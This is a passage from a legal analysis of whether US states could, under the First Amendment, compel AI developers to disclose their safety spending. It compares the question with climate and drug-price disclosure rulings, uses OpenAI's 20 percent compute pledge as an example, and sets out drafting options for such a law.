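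The developer could add that a statutory definition does not settle how people will read the number. In the conflict minerals case, Judges Randolph and Srinivasan disagreed about the label but agreed that the government cannot turn an opinion into a fact merely by defining a term. "Scope 1" means nothing to most readers apart from its definition. "Safety" already has an approving meaning, and few readers will look up what the statute left out, so a headline reporting that a company spends 3 percent on safety will sound like an accusation.

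A state could let each developer use its own definition. The Second Circuit's reasoning in *Volokh v. James* suggests that courts in New York would be more likely to accept this, because the company would be describing its own practice. But two developers doing identical work could then report 3 percent and 10.5 percent, and the second would look more than three times as committed to safety.

I find the state's argument convincing for the $120 million and the developer's more convincing for a single percentage. Few would deny that testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is safety work, and a dollar figure for that testing conveys little message. A percentage labelled "safety" depends on a disputed decision about how to classify $300 million, which readers can't see from the percentage. Courts have separated facts from opinions in other kinds of report, but none has yet done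 so in a company's accounts.

### Whether the subject is too controversial

An accurate figure can still fall outside *Zauderer* review if it is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a developer could argue that any disclosure about preventing one is controversial too.

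That argument goes too far. The cancer warnings implied that a product was dangerous, but a spending figure does not show how dangerous a model is or whether the money made it safer. A developer that thinks catastrophic risk is a fantasy could truthfully report that it spends nothing on it, and explain why. The developer might dislike the publicity, but companies with high emissions could make the same complaint about their emissions reports.

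The Fifth Circuit would probably agree, given how few subjects it considered controversial in the buyback case. The Ninth Circuit is harder to predict. It could easily avoid the issue by applying intermediate scrutiny, as it did in the Oregon and climate cases. The state would then have to show that publishing safety budgets does some good.

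## What a government would have to prove, and how drafting would change the outcome

A state defending a mandate to disclose safety spending under intermediate scrutiny could assert four interests: informing investors, informing customers, reducing the risk of a catastrophe, and preventing misleading claims about safety.

If the state says the mandate's purpose is to inform the public, it can easily show that publishing a figure does so, but courts have generally held that satisfying curiosity is too weak a reason to compel speech. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a substantial interest, but the state would then need evidence that publishing a budget makes them less likely.

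### Informing investors and customers

The investor interest is the safest one to plead, because the majority in the November climate ruling accepted it for Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The state would still have to show that investors would use a safety-spending figure. The best evidence would be testimony from fund managers and lenders who have asked developers for that figure, or examples of AI failures that cost a developer revenue. General calls for more disclosure about AI, such as the SEC advisory committee's recommendation, would help less because they are not specific to safety spending.

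The customer interest is weaker, since a company-wide budget reveals little about any one product. A state might strengthen it by following Oregon's drug law. The Ninth Circuit noted that the legislature wrote its reasons into the bill, describing Oregon as a "major purchaser of prescription drugs". A state that buys AI systems for its hospitals and schools could make a similar finding if its purchasing officials would use the figure, though they would probably care more about how a particular model had performed in tests. The customer interest therefore better supports a duty to report what a developer spent on testing each model than a duty to report a company-wide total.

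A state should also settle on its reasons early. In the climate case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* (2025) argued that California had previously disclaimed the goal of reducing emissions. The court accepted that goal anyway, but the challengers could not have made this argument if the legislative record had been consistent.

### Whether reporting a budget would reduce catastrophic risk

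To rely on this interest, a state would have to prove that publication changes what developers spend and that this change makes their models safer. The emissions studies that helped California would be of little use here because they concerned pollution rather than spending.

None of the rulings on conflict minerals, drug prices, emissions or training data relied on research into whether reporting a budget changes the budget. A state would have to bring such research to court, and the results might not favor it. A developer embarrassed by a low figure might hire more safety researchers or reclassify existing work as safety research. A developer that learned it was spending twice as much on safety as its rivals might cut back.

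AI companies would also be hard to study. Few companies train the largest models, and a law like SB 53 would cover nearly all of them, leaving hardly any for comparison. Researchers would also need figures from before the mandate.

A state could create a baseline by collecting the figures confidentially for two years and then publishing them. If spending changed once publication began, the state would have some evidence that publication affects spending, although one large company's decision could account for most of the change. This would partly solve the problem the SEC faced in the buyback case, where the best evidence might have come from the rule itself. But developers would probably sue in the first year, before the state had any results. A state would do better to rely mainly on the investor interest and plead catastrophic risk as a supporting interest.

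### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power

The fourth interest, preventing misleading claims, is the one California failed to support in the climate case. A state regulating AI developers could cite a well-documented pledge by OpenAI.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to study how to control future AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported the following May that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but executives routinely rejected the team's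 requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the total left to the fourth.

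In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), a group of senators asked whether the company planned to honor the commitment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered publicly on August 1, 2024. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI told the senators that it had never meant the pledge for a single team and was still keeping it.

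The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's position, because the company wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent AI, which means making such systems act as people intend. Company-wide safety work covers much more, including keeping today's chatbots from giving dangerous advice.

The total is just as unclear. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 1,000 units in the fourth year. If it owed 5 percent of the original amount each year, safety work would get 5 units in the fourth year, or half a percent of the computing power the company then had. If it owed 20 percent of its current computing power, safety work would get 200 units.

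### Whether the pledge would fill the gap in California's evidence

In one respect, this is better evidence than California's example of a company that used green branding and lobbied against climate bills. OpenAI made a numerical promise about what a safety-spending mandate would measure, and people who knew the team's work said the company had not kept it.

The pledge alone would still not be enough. Morrison Foerster explains that the court in the climate case looked for routine deception, and this is one promise by one company. The people who disputed it spoke anonymously, and OpenAI says it is keeping its word. The four-year period does not end until July 2027. Even a broken promise is not necessarily deceptive, because a company can make a commitment sincerely and later change its priorities. A state would need similar claims from several developers and internal records showing that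 the claims were wrong.

A developer would add that the state could simply enforce SB 53's existing ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's best answer is that it can hardly tell whether a claim about spending is false without the records a mandate would produce.

The pledge would help the state more if a court proposed voluntary disclosure as a milder alternative, as the Ninth Circuit did in the climate case. OpenAI volunteered a figure, and a year later there was still no agreement about which work counted, what total to use or when the company had to deliver. That is good evidence that investors learn little from voluntary figures that lack a common definition.

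### Five ways to write the law

The table gives the likely result in the Ninth Circuit if the Supreme Court keeps the current definition of commercial speech. "Safety share" means safety spending as a percentage of research spending.

| What developers would have to do | Likely test | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| File dollar, staff and computing figures with an agency that publishes them | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably valid, with evidence that investors would use them |
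| Post a safety share on their own websites | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | More likely to fail than survive |
| Explain whether their spending is adequate | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| Display a government-worded label if they spend little | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | Almost certainly unconstitutional |
| Include contractors and grantees in their figures | Depends on whose spending they report | Payments to them probably valid, their own budgets probably not |

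A draft that requires developers to file figures with an agency combines the features that courts have treated most favorably. The figures describe the developer's own past conduct, and the state publishes them itself, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Riley*. Judge Mosman's opinion striking down Oregon's drug law also supports this approach. According to the Ninth Circuit, he called companies' explanations of price increases "the only non-factual information" the law required, so he treated the cost figures, including spending on safety research, as factual.

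Dollar figures are the easiest of the three to defend because companies already keep accounts. Staff figures require a rule for people who split their time between safety and other work. Computing figures require a unit of measurement and a rule for training runs that serve two purposes. The draft's weak point is the connection to investors. Judge Bea would not let Oregon demand even the cost of safety research on a single drug, and a court that shared his view would apply strict scrutiny to a company-wide total.

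**Posting a safety share.** A duty to post information on a company's own website can still involve commercial speech, as Judge Bernal found in the training data case. But a single percentage does not show how the state classified work that serves both safety and performance, so it is harder to defend as a plain fact. The state would also have to explain why it could not collect and publish the underlying figures itself. It might reply that more people visit a developer's website than an agency's, but investors, the audience its argument most depends on, know how to find a public filing.

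A requirement that developers explain whether their safety spending is adequate has the same defects as California's climate risk reporting requirement. To call its safety budget adequate, a developer would have to predict what its models might do and decide how much risk is acceptable.

The state could cite the Fifth Circuit's buyback ruling and *Stolfi*, since both courts accepted a company's explanation of why it had made a business decision as factual. "We spent $120 million because we doubled our testing team" is that kind of explanation, but "$120 million is enough" is an opinion. The draft would also produce little useful information, because hardly any company would publicly admit to spending too little.

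A label for low spenders might read "This developer spends less on safety than the state recommends." It would have most of the defects of the conflict minerals phrase, because the company would have to repeat the government's criticism of it. California lost the glyphosate case, *NAWG v. Rob Bonta*, partly because it had less burdensome ways to convey its message than making businesses convey it, according to the court's summary. Judge Schroeder dissented and would at least have let the lower court consider the state's newest wording first.

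Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment* reports that a federal judge recently temporarily blocked New Mexico's requirement to label any product intentionally made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. The ruling suggests that even a label about a product's contents can fail a First Amendment challenge. It is much easier to establish whether a pan contains PFAS than whether a developer's budget is too low. If a state considers a budget too low, it can publish that opinion itself.

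**Including contractors and grantees.** Suppose a developer pays a university laboratory $30 million for safety research. The payment is in the developer's own accounts, and requiring the developer to report it resembles the SEC's payments rule for oil and mining companies. If the mandate excluded such payments, a developer that relies on outside researchers would look less careful than one that employs its own.

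The law might go further and require the developer to report how the laboratory divided the $30 million between safety research and other work, or what the laboratory spent from other sources. This resembles Scope 3 reporting, which also depends on other people's data. The comparison is imperfect because a developer could write a reporting duty into each grant and might have only a few dozen recipients. Such a duty would make the figures more accurate, but the developer would still be reporting on someone else's conduct.

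Sokhansanj and Arnold give a reason for legislatures not to enact several of these duties together and let the courts remove whatever goes too far. A badly designed law can create a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend. For example, if a court struck down a label requirement in broad language, the ruling could easily damage the case for a simple filing requirement.

### Design choices and what they cost the public

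The most useful choice is to define each category by activity and tie it to accounting records. Oregon's law does something similar by requiring only "direct costs", which a company can trace to a particular drug, and the documents that support them. A form for the developer in the earlier example might look like this:

| Activity | Spending last year |
|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | $70 million |
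| Research on detecting deception by models | $50 million |
| Training models to follow instructions reliably | $300 million |
| All research | $4 billion |

The form never has to label anything "safety", and readers can decide whether to count the training. The law should also specify whether developers report the computing power they budgeted or the amount they used, over what period and out of what total, since OpenAI's pledge did not specify any of this. The public would lose the single number that makes companies easy to compare. The form would also miss valuable work that leaves no separate record, such as an engineer's decision to delay a release.

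Leaving room for an explanation has fewer drawbacks. A developer could use an open-ended space, like the one on Oregon's form, to argue that it takes more care than its spending indicates. The explanation should be voluntary, because requiring one would bring back the problems of the adequacy narrative. Some companies would use the space for advertising, but readers could still see the figures.

Confidential filing is a much larger concession. It would reduce the burden on developers and protect their plans from competitors, but it might not avoid First Amendment review, and it would defeat the government's interest in informing investors. Publishing only industry totals would not reliably inform investors while protecting those plans. If just two companies filed, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's, while everyone else would see only the total. Publishing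 each company's figures a year late would protect current plans better, but investors would get old information.

An overly broad trade-secret exception can have nearly the same effect as confidentiality. Oregon's definition covers any unpatented "compilation of information" that gives a business an advantage over competitors who do not know it, and drug companies have relied on it heavily. AI developers could make similar claims, especially about computing power, which might reveal the scale of their next model. A better exception would let them withhold details of individual projects but not annual totals. The law should state that rule before anyone files, to limit takings claims.

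A severability clause should list each reporting duty separately, so that a defect in one does not invalidate the others. But removing one duty can make the remaining figures misleading. If a court struck the training line from the form above, the public would see only $120 million and might assume that the developer did nothing else for safety. The legislature could avoid this by providing that if a court strikes one of certain linked lines, the others are removed too, but a single defect could then eliminate them all.

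The statute should also state exactly what the agency may collect and publish. This would reduce the risk of losing on administrative law grounds, as the SEC did twice, and would keep officials from adding duties that are harder to defend, as Oregon's agency did with its narrative requirement on price increases. But a detailed statute goes out of date. If AI systems took over much of the safety research, a staff count would fall even as the work increased, and the agency would need a new law to change the measure.

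### The objection that figures also carry a message

Developers can argue that even the plainest filing compels speech on a contested subject. The state would have chosen which spending to report based on what it associates with safety, and readers would take low figures as a sign of carelessness. A developer might believe that good engineering throughout the company prevents more accidents than a separate safety team, yet it would have to publish figures that make it look irresponsible. Removing the word "safety" from the form would not help much, because journalists would still use it in their headlines. In the climate case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly argued that emissions figures were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

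This is the developers' best argument, and careful definitions answer only part of it. The climate majority would answer that a company can report a figure without accepting blame or endorsing the state's policy. A state could weaken the objection further by requiring a breakdown of all research spending, including product development and basic science, so that safety work is one item among several. The public would learn more, but developers would have more spending to classify and more trade secrets to claim.

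### The objection that these limits endanger financial reporting

The state can reply that if a figure is too controversial to require because a company must choose a category, rules requiring ordinary financial accounts are at risk too. A company has to decide whether an engineer who improves a product is doing research or routine maintenance before it can report its research expense. Some accounting rules have also been bitterly contested, including the requirement to deduct the cost of employees' stock options from reported profits, which technology companies fought for years.

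Developers could answer that financial categories have a long history and help investors value shares. That argument would protect most existing rules but make each new category suspect simply because it is new. Novelty is a poor reason to reject a dollar figure that a company can take from its own records.

The state's objection applies to the adequacy narrative too. Since 2002, federal law has required managers of public companies to report whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective. That report is a judgment about whether the company has done enough, so a ruling against compelling any such judgment would endanger the 2002 requirement. A narrower ruling could distinguish that requirement from the adequacy narrative, because managers assess financial controls against an established framework and the subject is not politically divisive. AI developers have no similarly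 settled standard for how much safety work is enough.
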